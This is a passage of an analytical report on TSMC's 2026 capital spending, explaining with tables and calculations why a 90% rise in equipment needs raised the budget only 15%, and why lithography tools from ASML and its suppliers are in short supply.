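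Once it has approval, TSMC orders tools and hires builders. A tool may arrive many months after it is ordered, and much of the payment may come later still. TSMC counts capital expenditure in the quarter when it pays, so an order placed in late 2026 for a tool due in 2027 may add little to 2026 spending, even though TSMC is already under contract to buy the tool.

Two other large sums are easy to confuse with the budget. In May the board approved a transfer of up to $20 billion to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, which becomes capital expenditure only when the subsidiary spends it. TSMC has also announced $265 billion of investment in Arizona, without a schedule. Taiwan's government approved $44 billion of TSMC's US investments between December 2020 and September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026).

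### From $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion

TSMC changed its budget and its forecast of revenue growth at different times during 2026:

| Earnings call | Capital budget for 2026 | Forecast revenue growth in 2026, in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| January | $52–56 billion | Close to 30% |
| April | High end of $52–56 billion | Above 30% |
| July | $60–64 billion | Slightly above 40% |
| October | $60–64 billion | About 44% |

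The midpoint of the range rose from $54 billion to $62 billion, which is the 15% increase in TrendForce's *TSMC Lifts 2026 Capex 15% to $60-64B* (2026). Part of that increase was already known in July, because TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, was using $56 billion as the year's figure in April. The new midpoint is 11% above that figure.

In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company moved to the high end because demand for AI chips was strong and it was trying to get tools delivered sooner. Earlier delivery raises 2026 spending even if TSMC doesn't buy more tools overall, because it brings forward payments that would have fallen in 2027.

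In July, Wei again cited demand as the first reason, but this time he also cited inflation in tool prices as the second. TSMC didn't say how much of the $8 billion increase came from higher prices, which raise spending without adding capacity.

Morningstar saw the July increase as a response to cloud companies raising their own budgets for 2027. This is only partly convincing, because TSMC was spending to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. In January, Wei said that TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, since a new fab takes two to three years to build. The cloud companies' 2027 budgets could justify the increase only if TSMC took them as a sign of what those companies would buy later.

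The same delay explains why TSMC could raise its revenue forecast in October without changing its capital budget, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. The additional revenue came from fabs that were already running.

### The fourth quarter

TSMC's quarterly spending has been uneven. The table also shows operating cash flow, the cash a company's ordinary business brings in before it pays for fabs and tools.

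| Quarter | Revenue | Capital expenditure | Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure in NT$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $33.7bn | $11.5bn | 34% | NT$726bn | NT$357bn |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9bn | $11.1bn | 31% | NT$699bn | NT$351bn |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2bn | $15.7bn | 39% | NT$783bn | NT$496bn |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7bn | $13.8bn | 30% | NT$920bn | NT$443bn |

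The third-quarter figures come from Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of the October call. Spending in the first three quarters of 2026 was almost as high as in the whole of 2025:

11.1 + 15.7 + 13.8 = $40.6 billion

TSMC has to spend another $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of the range, or $23.4 billion to reach the top. That would be 24% to 49% more than it spent in the second quarter, when its spending was the highest of the year so far, and 41% to 70% more than in the third.

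Spending also rose at the end of 2025, but by much less. It increased 19%, from $9.7 billion in the third quarter (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025) to $11.5 billion in the fourth. A 19% increase in the fourth quarter of 2026 would bring that quarter's spending to about $16.4 billion and the year's total to $57 billion, $3 billion below the bottom of TSMC's range.

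Two facts still support the range. TSMC repeated it in mid-October, when it already knew how much it had spent in the third quarter, and its forecast at the same point in 2025 was accurate. It had narrowed that year's range from $38–42 billion to $40–42 billion, according to Stock Alarm's copy of the call, and then spent $40.9 billion. But it needed a much smaller increase in spending that year. In October 2026 it kept the full $4 billion range with less than three months of the year left, so it may have been less sure when payments would fall due.

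A small shortfall in spending would be weak evidence about demand for chips. At today's prices, $3 billion buys fewer than twenty EUV machines. If a few shipments arrived in January instead of December, the payments could move into 2027 without TSMC cancelling anything. The shortfall couldn't have reduced 2026 revenue, because the new tools wouldn't have been producing chips that year.

If spending fell several billion dollars short, the most likely explanation would be late tools or slow construction, and some capacity might start later than planned. In July, though, Huang said that TSMC didn't foresee any bottlenecks.

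TSMC's 2027 budget, which it should announce in January, will help show whether the company has delayed spending or cut it. Delayed payments would add to the 2027 budget, but if TSMC had lost confidence in demand, it would probably lower its 2027 plans too. The board approved almost $41 billion in November, after the third quarter had ended, which is evidence against a cutback.

### What the money buys

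TSMC divides its budget by technology. In July it kept the shares it had given in January: 70–80% for advanced process technologies, about 10% for specialty technologies, such as those for image sensors and car chips, and 10–20% for advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other uses. At the middle of the budget range, these shares come to:

- $43–50 billion for advanced process technologies;
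- about $6 billion for specialty technologies;
- $6–12 billion for packaging, testing, masks and other uses.

Only part of the money for advanced nodes goes to the newest one. In the past, TSMC stopped adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target, but in April it announced a larger expansion of 3 nm because of demand for AI chips.

The amount for packaging is especially unclear. When an analyst asked for a separate figure in July, Wei replied that TSMC moves money to wherever the bottleneck is, whether in wafer production or in packaging and testing. For example, TSMC had to buy more testers because some customers' products turned out to need more testing. Advanced packaging used to take 10% of capital spending or less. Its share has probably risen, but outsiders can't calculate it because TSMC groups packaging with testers and masks.

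The midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget range is 52% above its 2025 spending, but it will add less than 52% more capacity than the 2025 spending did, because each new node costs more to equip and tool prices are rising.

TSMC doesn't divide the budget between tools and buildings, but some of the board's approvals give an idea of the split. In May the board approved $21.0 billion for advanced-process capacity and machinery, about two thirds of the total, and $10.3 billion for real estate and leases, according to Washinmura's *TSMC Board Approves $31.28 Billion Capital Budget for Advanced Process Equipment* (2026). This AI-generated summary of TSMC's filing is a weak source, but its figures do add up to the total that TSMC announced.

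November's approval had a different mix. EconoTimes reported that $19.4 billion of it, or 48%, was for advanced-node tools. The other 52% included tools for packaging and older nodes, as well as buildings.

If a third of the 2026 budget went to property, as in the May approval, that would be about $20 billion. The actual amount could be quite different because TSMC builds each fab before installing its tools. The share for property is therefore likely to be high when TSMC starts many fabs at once and to fall as it equips them.

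### Spending as a share of revenue

Capital intensity is capital expenditure, such as spending on fabs and tools, divided by revenue. In 2025, TSMC had capital expenditure of $40.9 billion and revenue of about $122 billion, so its capital intensity was about 33%. It was also about 33% in 2024.

For 2026, the calculation needs a forecast of fourth-quarter revenue. TSMC expects $52.3–54.3 billion. With the midpoint of $53.3 billion, revenue for the year comes to:

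35.9 + 40.2 + 46.7 + 53.3 = $176.1 billion

The capital budget is then 34–36% of revenue:

60 ÷ 176.1 ≈ 0.34

64 ÷ 176.1 ≈ 0.36

The exact revenue figure has little effect on the ratio. Revenue was at or above the top of TSMC's forecast in each of the first three quarters of 2026. If fourth-quarter revenue were $54.3 billion, the ratio would fall by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

TSMC is therefore spending about 50% more than in 2025, but its capital spending has barely risen as a share of revenue. In the first three quarters, the share didn't rise at all, with spending of $40.6 billion equal to 33% of the $122.8 billion in revenue. Any increase for the full year depends on the jump in fourth-quarter spending. If TSMC spent less than about $59 billion in 2026, the share would be no higher than in 2025.

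In April, Huang said that revenue should grow faster than capital spending over the next several years if TSMC did its job right, and that he didn't expect a sudden surge in capital intensity. The 2026 budget implies that spending will grow by 47–56%, compared with 44% for revenue, which fits his second expectation better than his first.

The ratio is a flawed measure of risk because it compares spending on future capacity with revenue from fabs that TSMC paid for years ago. A ratio of 35% looks comfortable while sales are growing by more than 40% a year, but customers can cut orders faster than TSMC can stop building a half-finished fab. If revenue fell by 20% and spending stayed at $62 billion, the ratio would rise from 35% to 44%.

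### Where the money comes from

TSMC can pay for its expansion from operating cash flow. In the first three quarters of 2026, its operations generated about NT$2,402 billion in cash, and it spent NT$1,290 billion of that, or 54%, on capital expenditure. In 2025 the share was roughly 56%.

TSMC also paid NT$442 billion in dividends during those three quarters, which still left about NT$670 billion, or roughly $21 billion. Its cash and marketable securities grew from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to $126 billion at the end of September, about twice the 2026 capital budget. TSMC has bonds and bank loans, but it didn't need new borrowing to cover its capital spending or dividends.

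Fourth-quarter capital spending could reach at most $23.4 billion under the budget, or about NT$744 billion at TSMC's assumed exchange rate of NT$31.8 per US dollar. That is less than the third quarter's operating cash flow of NT$920 billion, and TSMC expects revenue to rise again.

TSMC is therefore unlikely to slow down soon for lack of money. The expansion is still risky, because the cash comes largely from the same demand the new fabs are meant to serve. If orders for AI chips fell sharply, TSMC would have less reason to build the fabs and less cash coming in to pay for them. Its $126 billion reserve would give it time to adjust, but it would still own underused fabs.

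### Forecasts for 2027

In October, TSMC said it was too early to give a figure for capital spending after 2026, but analysts expect another large increase. According to Wallstreetcn, Goldman Sachs forecast $85 billion for 2027 and UBS $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion. These forecasts are 37%, 45% and 21% above the midpoint of the 2026 range.

TSMC's own guidance is much looser. Huang said in October that total spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than the $101 billion spent in the previous three years. If TSMC spends $62 billion in 2026, it needs only $39 billion over the next two years to match that total, which is less than it spent in 2025 alone. Wei was more direct in July, when he said of the capital budget, "you bet that will continue to increase."

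If TSMC's revenue grew by 25% in 2027, to about $220 billion, capital spending of $75 billion would put its capital intensity (capital spending as a share of revenue) at 34%, about the same as in 2026. Spending of $90 billion, as UBS forecasts, would raise it to 41%. To spend that much and keep the ratio at 35%, TSMC would have to increase revenue by about 45%, slightly faster than it expects for 2026.

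## Why equipment needs rose 90% and the budget only 15%

Between December 2025 and July 2026, TSMC's forecast of the tools it needed to buy rose 90%. Over the same months, the midpoint of its 2026 capital budget rose 15%, from $54 billion to $62 billion. Part of the gap is because the budget also covers buildings. Most of it is probably due to timing, since TSMC can need a tool in one year and pay for it in the next.

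### What Cliff Hou said

Hou gave the figures on 2 September 2026 in a discussion with the heads of MediaTek, Foxconn and Unimicron at SEMICON Taiwan, the chip industry's yearly trade fair in Taipei. He said that if TSMC's need for equipment was 1 at the end of 2025, it was 1.5 a quarter later and 1.9 in July, according to 林's *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％* (2026). Hou said he had not seen such growth in 30 years. That covers his whole career at TSMC, which he joined in 1997, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Dr. Cliff Hou*.

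News reports disagree about the first-quarter figure. *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* (박, 2026) gives 1.25, citing Bloomberg and Taiwanese media. But the Taiwanese reports, from the Liberty Times and from the Central News Agency in Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026), give 1.5, so Hou almost certainly said 1.5.

With 1.5, the forecast rose 50% in the first quarter and another 27% by July, so the second increase was smaller. With 1.25, the second increase would have been larger, at 52% after a first rise of 25%.

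Reports also differ on the period the forecast covers, though a full year is better supported than a single quarter. Newtalk described a forecast of how much equipment TSMC needed to buy "this year" to meet customers' demand. 东方财富网's *台积电：同时盖20座晶圆厂也不够应付AI需求* (2026) similarly reported that TSMC estimated its customers' 2026 demand at the end of 2025 and planned its tool purchases from that. Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Sept. 3)* (2026) instead referred to "quarterly equipment procurement estimates". That could mean purchases in a single quarter, or a forecast for the year that TSMC updates every quarter, which would fit the dates Hou gave.

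Hou was talking about tools, so the forecast leaves out land, buildings and cleanrooms. He didn't say which kinds of tool TSMC needed more of, or whether the 1.9 ratio referred to the number of machines or the amount spent on them.

He also compared two forecasts for 2026, not 2026 with 2025. The increase over the previous year could be even larger, because TSMC was already planning to expand in December. Its January budget was 27–37% above its 2025 spending, as Wang (2026), in *TSMC plans record expenditure to meet AI demand*, reported. If the December tool forecast was about 32% above 2025 purchases, like the middle of that budget, the July forecast was about 2.5 times 2025 purchases:

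1.32 × 1.9 ≈ 2.5

Hou called the interval six months, but December to July is seven. TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) more accurately describes it as "just over half a year."

Hou, who also chairs the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association, used the figures to urge suppliers to add capacity faster, so he had a reason to choose a striking number. The figures may still be right, but TSMC hasn't published the forecast behind them, so outsiders can't check it.

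### From forecast to payment

"Demand nearly doubled" describes only the earliest of five stages between needing a tool and finishing paying for it:

- A forecast is TSMC's own estimate of the tools it will need. TSMC can raise or lower it at any time without owing a supplier anything.
- An order is a contract for a particular machine, with a price and a delivery date. The supplier may ask for a deposit.
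- Delivery is the machine's arrival at the fab. For large tools this can mean many crates, which engineers have to reassemble in the cleanroom.
- Installation includes connecting the machine to electricity, gases, water and pumps, then testing it until it processes wafers reliably.
- Payment often comes in instalments, such as a deposit with the order, most of the price around delivery and the rest once the tool has passed its tests.

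TSMC's 2020 orders show how much the figures for these stages can differ. The company had ordered at least 13 EUV machines for delivery in 2021 but might have needed 16 or 17, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Places Massive EUV Tools Order to Boost Capacity*, which relied on unnamed industry sources. A news report could have given TSMC's "demand" as 17 machines when it had ordered at least 13 and not yet received any of them.

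TSMC sometimes schedules shipping and installation long after it orders equipment. According to a TechPowerUp forum post that repeats anonymous supply-chain sources, TSMC had told suppliers which packaging tools it needed for 2026 and had ordered them, but was still working out when to ship and install them. The post is weak evidence, but this sequence is normal for expensive machinery.

Hou's figures do not measure how many tools TSMC ordered, received or installed. Readers could easily take Caixin Global's headline, that TSMC "Ramps Up Equipment Procurement", to mean that purchases had already risen by 90%.

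### Spending on buildings

TSMC raised its budget in the same month that its tool forecast reached 1.9, so the gap can't be due to an outdated budget. If TSMC had received and paid for all the additional tools in 2026, the budget would have risen much more.

How much more depends on the share of the budget that goes to tools, which was about two thirds in the board's May approval. At that share, a 90% rise in tool spending with no change in building costs would raise the whole budget by 60%:

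0.90 × 2/3 = 0.60

Spending on buildings therefore explains why a 90% rise in equipment needs would raise the budget by only about 60%, but not why the budget rose only 15%. To explain the whole gap, tools would have to make up only about 17% of the budget, far below the share the approvals suggest.

Cutting other spending couldn't have made up the difference either. If TSMC had spent nothing on buildings, its budget would still have risen by 27%. But it was building far more fabs at once than ever before, so its spending on buildings probably grew.

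### A cheaper mix of tools

Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware suggested that the number of tools isn't proportional to their cost. If 1.9 is a ratio of machine counts, TSMC could have added many inexpensive ones. Many of the machines that test or package chips cost a small fraction of what an EUV machine does.

Some evidence supports this, such as TSMC's unplanned purchases of testers. Its investment was also increasing sales at suppliers of packaging and inspection equipment, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 2nm, CoWoS, and CoPoS broadly lift Taiwan's equipment, materials, and packaging*.

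But the additional machines would have to be extremely cheap. If tools make up two thirds of the budget and the whole 15% increase went to them, TSMC's spending on tools rose by 22.5%. To get 90% more machines for 22.5% more money, TSMC would have to pay only a quarter as much for each additional machine as for the average one it had already planned to buy:

22.5 ÷ 90 = 0.25

TSMC's breakdown of the budget uses ranges too wide to explain the gap. The stated range for packaging, testing, mask-making and other uses stayed at 10–20% from January to July. If their true share moved from the bottom of that range to the top, spending on them would have risen by $7 billion, from $5.4 billion to $12.4 billion, which is almost the entire increase in the budget.

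A cheaper mix of equipment may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. TSMC was also expanding 3 nm production, and equipment gets more expensive with every new generation of chip, as an analyst told Fortune (2021). Part of the July increase also went to higher tool prices, which leaves less money for additional machines.

### Tools that TSMC pays for later

Timing can explain a gap of this size without unusual assumptions about prices or buildings. Part of the 2026 budget was for tools TSMC had ordered before 2026, and changing the forecast during 2026 couldn't affect the number of those tools. Tools that TSMC added to its plans in the spring or summer might arrive in 2027, in which case it would pay only a deposit on them in 2026.

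TSMC may also want some of them to arrive later, when their cleanrooms are ready.

TSMC's board approved $146.6 billion in 2026, which fits this explanation. The figure shows that TSMC was committing to much more than it would pay for during the year, although it isn't a record of tool orders. SemiWiki expected TSMC's quarterly spending to keep rising over the following twelve months.

The timing of the two increases is harder to explain. By the end of the first quarter the tool forecast had risen by 50%, but in April TSMC only moved its budget to the high end of the existing range, about $2 billion above the midpoint. The forecast then rose by another 40% of its original level, and in July TSMC raised the budget by about $6 billion. If TSMC expected to pay for the same share of the additional tools by the end of the year each time, the budget should have risen more in April than in July.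 Suppliers may have agreed to deliver some tools sooner, as TSMC was asking them to do in April, or higher prices may have made up much of the July increase.

### Tools that suppliers can't deliver in time

TSMC may have had no choice but to make some payments late. In June, Wei listed equipment among the bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, according to *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026). 凤凰网's *台积电历史性扩张：全球在建晶圆工厂接近20座 设备采购预估值翻倍* (2026) reported that tool suppliers were under pressure to deliver, but called a shortage of construction workers the biggest constraint.

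A rough comparison with the world market suggests that suppliers would have struggled to deliver all the equipment TSMC needed in 2026. Two thirds of the original $54 billion budget is $36 billion, which becomes about $68 billion if TSMC's needs rose by 90% in money terms. SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, projected that worldwide spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs would pass $150 billion for the first time in 2027. TSMC would therefore have needed at least 45% of the world's equipment in 2026, while memory makers and other foundries were expanding too. The comparison isn't exact, because TSMC's figure includes some packaging and testing tools that may fall outside SEMI's category.

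There is a precedent from 2022, when demand for fab equipment was so high that TSMC couldn't spend its full capital budget and some purchases moved into 2023, according to AnandTech's *TSMC and ASML*. Spending in 2022 was heading for about $40 billion, the low end of TSMC's range. Wei said at the time that toolmakers were having supply problems themselves, which lengthened tool delivery times for both advanced and older nodes.

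In 2022, TSMC budgeted for the tools before it learned that they would be late. In 2026, it may have left late tools out of the budget from the start. That would explain how Huang could say in July that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks, though Wei had named equipment as one a month earlier. Huang could have meant only that suppliers would deliver the tools in the budget.

The evidence doesn't show how many tools TSMC chose to schedule for 2027 and how many it wanted sooner. Either way, the payment moves to a later year, so the effect on the capital budget is the same. The difference matters more to customers, because a late tool can delay the capacity they are waiting for.

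TSMC may also never order some of the tools. Buyers who fear a shortage sometimes ask for more than they need, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) warned that this could leave the industry with too much equipment if AI demand slowed. It offered no evidence that TSMC was asking for more than it needed. Hou complained that even the current expansion couldn't meet demand, and the board's large approvals suggest that TSMC intends to spend the money.

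### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how a 90% rise in equipment needs can raise the budget by about 15%. Suppose a chipmaker plans to spend 100 this year, 75 on tools and 25 on buildings and everything else. Its need for tools then rises by 90%, but suppliers can deliver only 15% of the additional tools this year. The company pays for those in full and puts down a 10% deposit on the rest.

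| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Additional tools needed | 90% of 75 | 67.5 |
| Delivered and paid for this year | 15% of 67.5 | 10.1 |
| Still to be delivered | 67.5 − 10.1 | 57.4 |
| Deposits paid this year | 10% of 57.4 | 5.7 |
| New budget | 100 + 10.1 + 5.7 | 115.8 |

TSMC's budget rises by about 16%, although the company needs almost twice as many tools. It still owes 51.6 on the additional tools and will pay that amount in later years.

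Scaled to TSMC's original $54 billion budget, the increase would be about $8.5 billion, close to the actual $8 billion, and about $28 billion in payments would be left for later years. The analysts' 2027 forecasts in the previous section, from $75 billion to $90 billion, are $13–28 billion above the midpoint for 2026. That increase could include a large part of those payments.

The match with TSMC's budget doesn't confirm the assumptions in the table, because other assumptions can produce the same increase. If suppliers delivered only 5% of the additional tools this year but asked for a 20% deposit on the rest, the budget would again rise by about 16%. If they delivered 30% and the deposit stayed at the table's 10%, it would rise by 25%.

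Higher prices would also change the result. If the tools that made up 75 points of the original plan became 5% more expensive, they would add 3.75 points to the budget, a quarter of the 15-point increase, without any additional machines.

Outsiders don't know what share of TSMC's budget goes to tools, what share of the additional tools is due in 2026 or how large the deposits are. The example also assumes that spending on buildings stays constant and that the 90% is a rise in cost, but TSMC has confirmed neither. If the 90% is instead a rise in the number of machines, and the additional ones are cheaper than average, suppliers could be delivering a larger share of them this year than the example assumes.

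## Why chipmaking machines are in short supply

ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said this on 14 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Three months earlier, ASML's managers had told analysts that capacity would be sufficient. TSMC's Wendell Huang also said equipment supply was tight, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the October earnings call.

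### A queue or a shortage

Customers can wait a long time for a machine even when there is no shortage. Suppose a toolmaker builds 100 machines a year, customers order 100 a year, and each customer waits 18 months. The backlog (machines ordered but not yet delivered) stays at 150, and customers who plan ahead get their machines on time.

A shortage begins when customers need more than suppliers can deliver at current prices and lead times. If customers in the example start ordering 130 machines a year and output stays at 100, the backlog grows by 30 machines a year, and the wait lengthens to about 22 months after one year and 25 after two.

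In July 2026, ASML had orders for nearly all the standard EUV machines it planned to build in 2027, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's earnings call. Most new orders would have had to wait about a year and a half, until 2028. ASML still expected to meet demand, but by October customers had raised their forecasts again and it expected a shortage.

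Nordqvist (2026) pointed out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that the expected shortfall depends on customers' forecasts, which can change before ASML delivers the machines. The forecasts may also add up to more than the industry needs, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel could each plan capacity for the same AI chip even though only one of them will get most of the work.

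ASML could also shrink a shortage by charging more, but a moderate increase probably wouldn't deter many buyers. A chipmaker with a nearly finished fab loses far more by leaving it idle than by paying 10% extra for a machine, so higher prices would mostly move profit from chipmakers to ASML. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in July that the market gave the company more freedom on prices than in the past, but that long lead times would delay the effect.

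### Who makes the tools

| Type of tool | Main makers |
|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML for EUV; ASML, Nikon and Canon for older types |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Measurement and inspection | KLA, with smaller shares for Applied Materials, ASML and others |
| Packaging | Many companies, including Besi for bonding and Disco for cutting and grinding |
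| Testing | Advantest and Teradyne |

The evidence of a shortage is much stronger for lithography machines than for the other types. In October, Huang spoke about equipment in general and did not say which tools were hardest to get.

Several companies make deposition and etching tools. A chipmaker such as TSMC can choose between suppliers when it develops a new node, but it can't easily switch once production is under way. Engineers adjust each manufacturing step to a particular model of machine. If they replace it with a competitor's, they have to adjust the step again and prove that the chips still work, which can take months.

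Etching tools are simpler to build than EUV machines and use fewer parts that only one company can make. Their makers should be able to raise output faster, so a shortage would probably not last as long.

In a July interview, ASML (2026) reported very strong growth in its measurement and inspection business, which competes with KLA in part of the market. Its managers told analysts that advanced nodes need more checks during production, which should raise demand for KLA's tools too.

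Packaging equipment has the widest choice of suppliers. The TSS2 consortium brings together 19 Taiwanese TSMC suppliers, most of which make packaging equipment, according to *Gudeng chairman says AI demand not just hype* (Wang, 2026). The market for testing equipment is more concentrated, and TSMC's unplanned purchases of testers in 2026 show that demand for them can rise without a new fab.

A production line can't run without all of these tools. If the EUV machines arrive on time but the etching tools are six months late, the fab can't sell chips for those six months.

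### ASML's record quarter

ASML's third-quarter sales were €11.7 billion, 25% higher than in the second quarter and about 55% higher than a year earlier. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that the company's net profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier. ASML sold 113 new lithography machines of all types, compared with 86 in the second quarter, according to Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026). It sold 67 in the first quarter.

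ASML expects fourth-quarter sales of €14.2–15.2 billion, about 25% more than in the third quarter. This makes TSMC's plan to sharply raise capital spending at the end of the year somewhat more plausible, since more machines should be reaching chipmakers. But TSMC needs its own spending to rise by at least 41%, and ASML also sells to many other companies.

Outsiders can't tell how fast ASML's backlog is growing. In October 2025, the company still published its new orders for the quarter, which totaled €5.4 billion, including €3.6 billion for EUV (ASML, 2025). In July 2026, Dassen declined to share order figures or say how much of the planned 2028 output customers had already ordered. In October, Fouquet said only that the order book had been gaining momentum every quarter.

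### EUV output through 2028

ASML makes two versions of its EUV machine. TSMC uses the standard version, which ASML calls "low NA", and ASML's expansion plans mainly cover it. Fabs print coarser layers with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines.

ASML (2026) published its capacity plans in July. The 2027 and 2028 figures in this table apply ASML's 30% increases to the 2026 figures.

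| Machines per year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, planned | 2028, under study in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV | At most 43 | About 65 | About 85 | About 110 |
| Immersion DUV | About 130 | About 130 | About 170 | About 220 |

In *ASML Holding NV*, a transcript of an interview with ASML's managers, Fouquet said that 65 EUV machines would be an increase of more than 50%. The 2025 figure for EUV follows from that statement.

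Chipmakers will gain more capacity than the number of machines suggests, because newer models process more wafers per hour. ASML expects the EUV machines it ships in 2027 to add about 45% more wafer capacity than those it ships in 2026, with only 30% more machines. On average, each machine would therefore be about 12% more productive:

1.45 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.12

By SemiAnalysis's older estimates, a 3 nm fab processing 100,000 wafers a month would need nearly seventy EUV machines, more than ASML expected to ship to all its customers in 2026. Even if today's faster machines halved the number needed, ASML's yearly output would equip only about two such fabs.

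In July, investors welcomed the planned increases. Reuters reported that they might ease fears of a bottleneck for AI, and ASML's shares rose nearly 4% (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). By October, ASML considered them too small and was looking for ways to expand further, especially in 2028 and later, but it gave no new figure for the number of machines.

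### Why ASML can't expand faster

ASML's managers said they could reach about 110 EUV machines a year in their existing buildings, so floor space was not the main limit in July. They were moving prototypes and research machines out of the assembly bays and shortening the time each new machine spends there. ASML also began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, but it can add little to output in 2027 because construction has only just started.

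Production of specialised parts, above all the optics, is harder to increase. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine operates in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Carl Zeiss, a German optics company, is the only supplier of these mirrors. Each one has dozens of extremely thin layers, and its surface must be smooth to within a fraction of an atom's width. Zeiss can't quickly outsource this work because no other factory has the equipment to polish and measure the mirrors.

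In the light source, a powerful laser from another German company, Trumpf, hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a hot gas that gives off EUV light. To make more machines, ASML therefore has to persuade several highly specialised companies to expand at the same time, and it can increase output only as fast as the slowest of them.

Bill Chiu, whose company Gudeng makes the pods that carry EUV masks at TSMC, also sees Zeiss as the bottleneck. According to Wang, Chiu cited the limited supply of optics as one reason to doubt Elon Musk's plan for a 2 nm chip factory called Terafab. Chiu knows the industry as a supplier and is not an authority on Zeiss's production, but ASML's experience with immersion machines supports his view.

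In 2025, ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers ended up wanting in 2026, so shipments were low in the first half of 2026. ASML expected to ship more in the second half, but only enough to reach about 130 machines for the year, the same as in 2025.

ASML can draw on earlier investments for the planned increases. Its managers said that ASML and its suppliers had already spent heavily on the parts with the longest lead times, and were now trying to get as much as possible out of that capacity. Once they are using all of it, further growth will depend on new investments that take longer to produce results. This helps explain why ASML is looking for extra output mainly in 2028 and later.

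### Why TSMC will wait until 2030 for High NA

ASML's newer version of EUV is called High NA. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. A higher NA lets a machine print finer details, by this formula:

smallest detail = k × wavelength ÷ NA

The factor k depends on the manufacturing process. Both versions use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, but the NA is 0.33 in a standard machine and 0.55 in a High NA machine. If k is 0.32, the smallest detail shrinks from about 13 nm to about 8 nm.

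A chipmaker can also print very fine patterns on a standard machine by splitting one layer into two or three exposures, a method called multi-patterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. High NA saves money only if one exposure on the more expensive machine costs less than several on the cheaper one.

TSMC doesn't expect High NA to suit volume production until 2030. According to Wallstreetcn, C.C. Wei said in October that the technology would be maturing by then and its cost would be suitable. He rejected an analyst's suggestion that adopting it later than competitors would put TSMC at a disadvantage. ASML agrees that the cost advantage depends on making the machines as mature as its standard ones, but it is more optimistic about the timing. In July it announced that Intel was already using High NA to make some of its Core Ultra processors.

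The size of AI chips gives TSMC another reason to wait before using High NA machines. With today's masks, a High NA machine prints only half the area that a standard machine can print in one exposure. An AI accelerator die that nearly fills the standard area would need two exposures joined precisely in the middle. Larger masks could restore the full area, and TSMC plans to move towards 12-inch masks in 2031, a year after it starts using High NA.

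TSMC's delay in adopting High NA machines probably adds to the shortage of standard ones. TSMC plans to start volume production of A14 in 2028, so it will have to print that node's finest layers without High NA, and any layer that needs two exposures takes twice as much machine time. Switching earlier wouldn't have solved the shortage, though, because ASML planned to ship only four or five High NA machines in 2026.

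### Competition from memory makers

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three largest makers of DRAM (the main type of working memory), buy the same EUV and immersion machines as TSMC. In the second quarter of 2026, machines for making memory chips accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales, and machines for making logic chips, such as processors, accounted for 51%.

ASML expected its machine sales to memory makers to rise by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic. If sales for the whole year were split almost evenly between memory and logic, as they were in the second quarter, and all logic sales grew by 25%, memory makers would account for about two thirds of the growth in ASML's machine sales.

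ASML's managers said memory makers need more machines because high DRAM prices have led them to build more fabs, and because each new generation of DRAM needs more EUV and immersion layers. Memory makers are also replacing several DUV exposures with a single EUV exposure because it costs less, so they would need more EUV machines even if they made the same number of wafers.

An EUV machine that goes to SK Hynix instead of TSMC isn't necessarily a loss for the AI industry, because accelerators need memory as well as processors.

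TSMC also competes with other chipmakers for these machines. Intel and Samsung need EUV machines to make their own processors and chips for foundry customers. Chinese companies can't buy EUV machines because of export controls, but they compete with TSMC for DUV machines. ASML expected China to bring in about 20% of its 2026 sales, mainly from tools for older kinds of logic chip. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) cites SEMI figures showing nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030, all of which will need tools.

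### TSMC's share of the world's equipment

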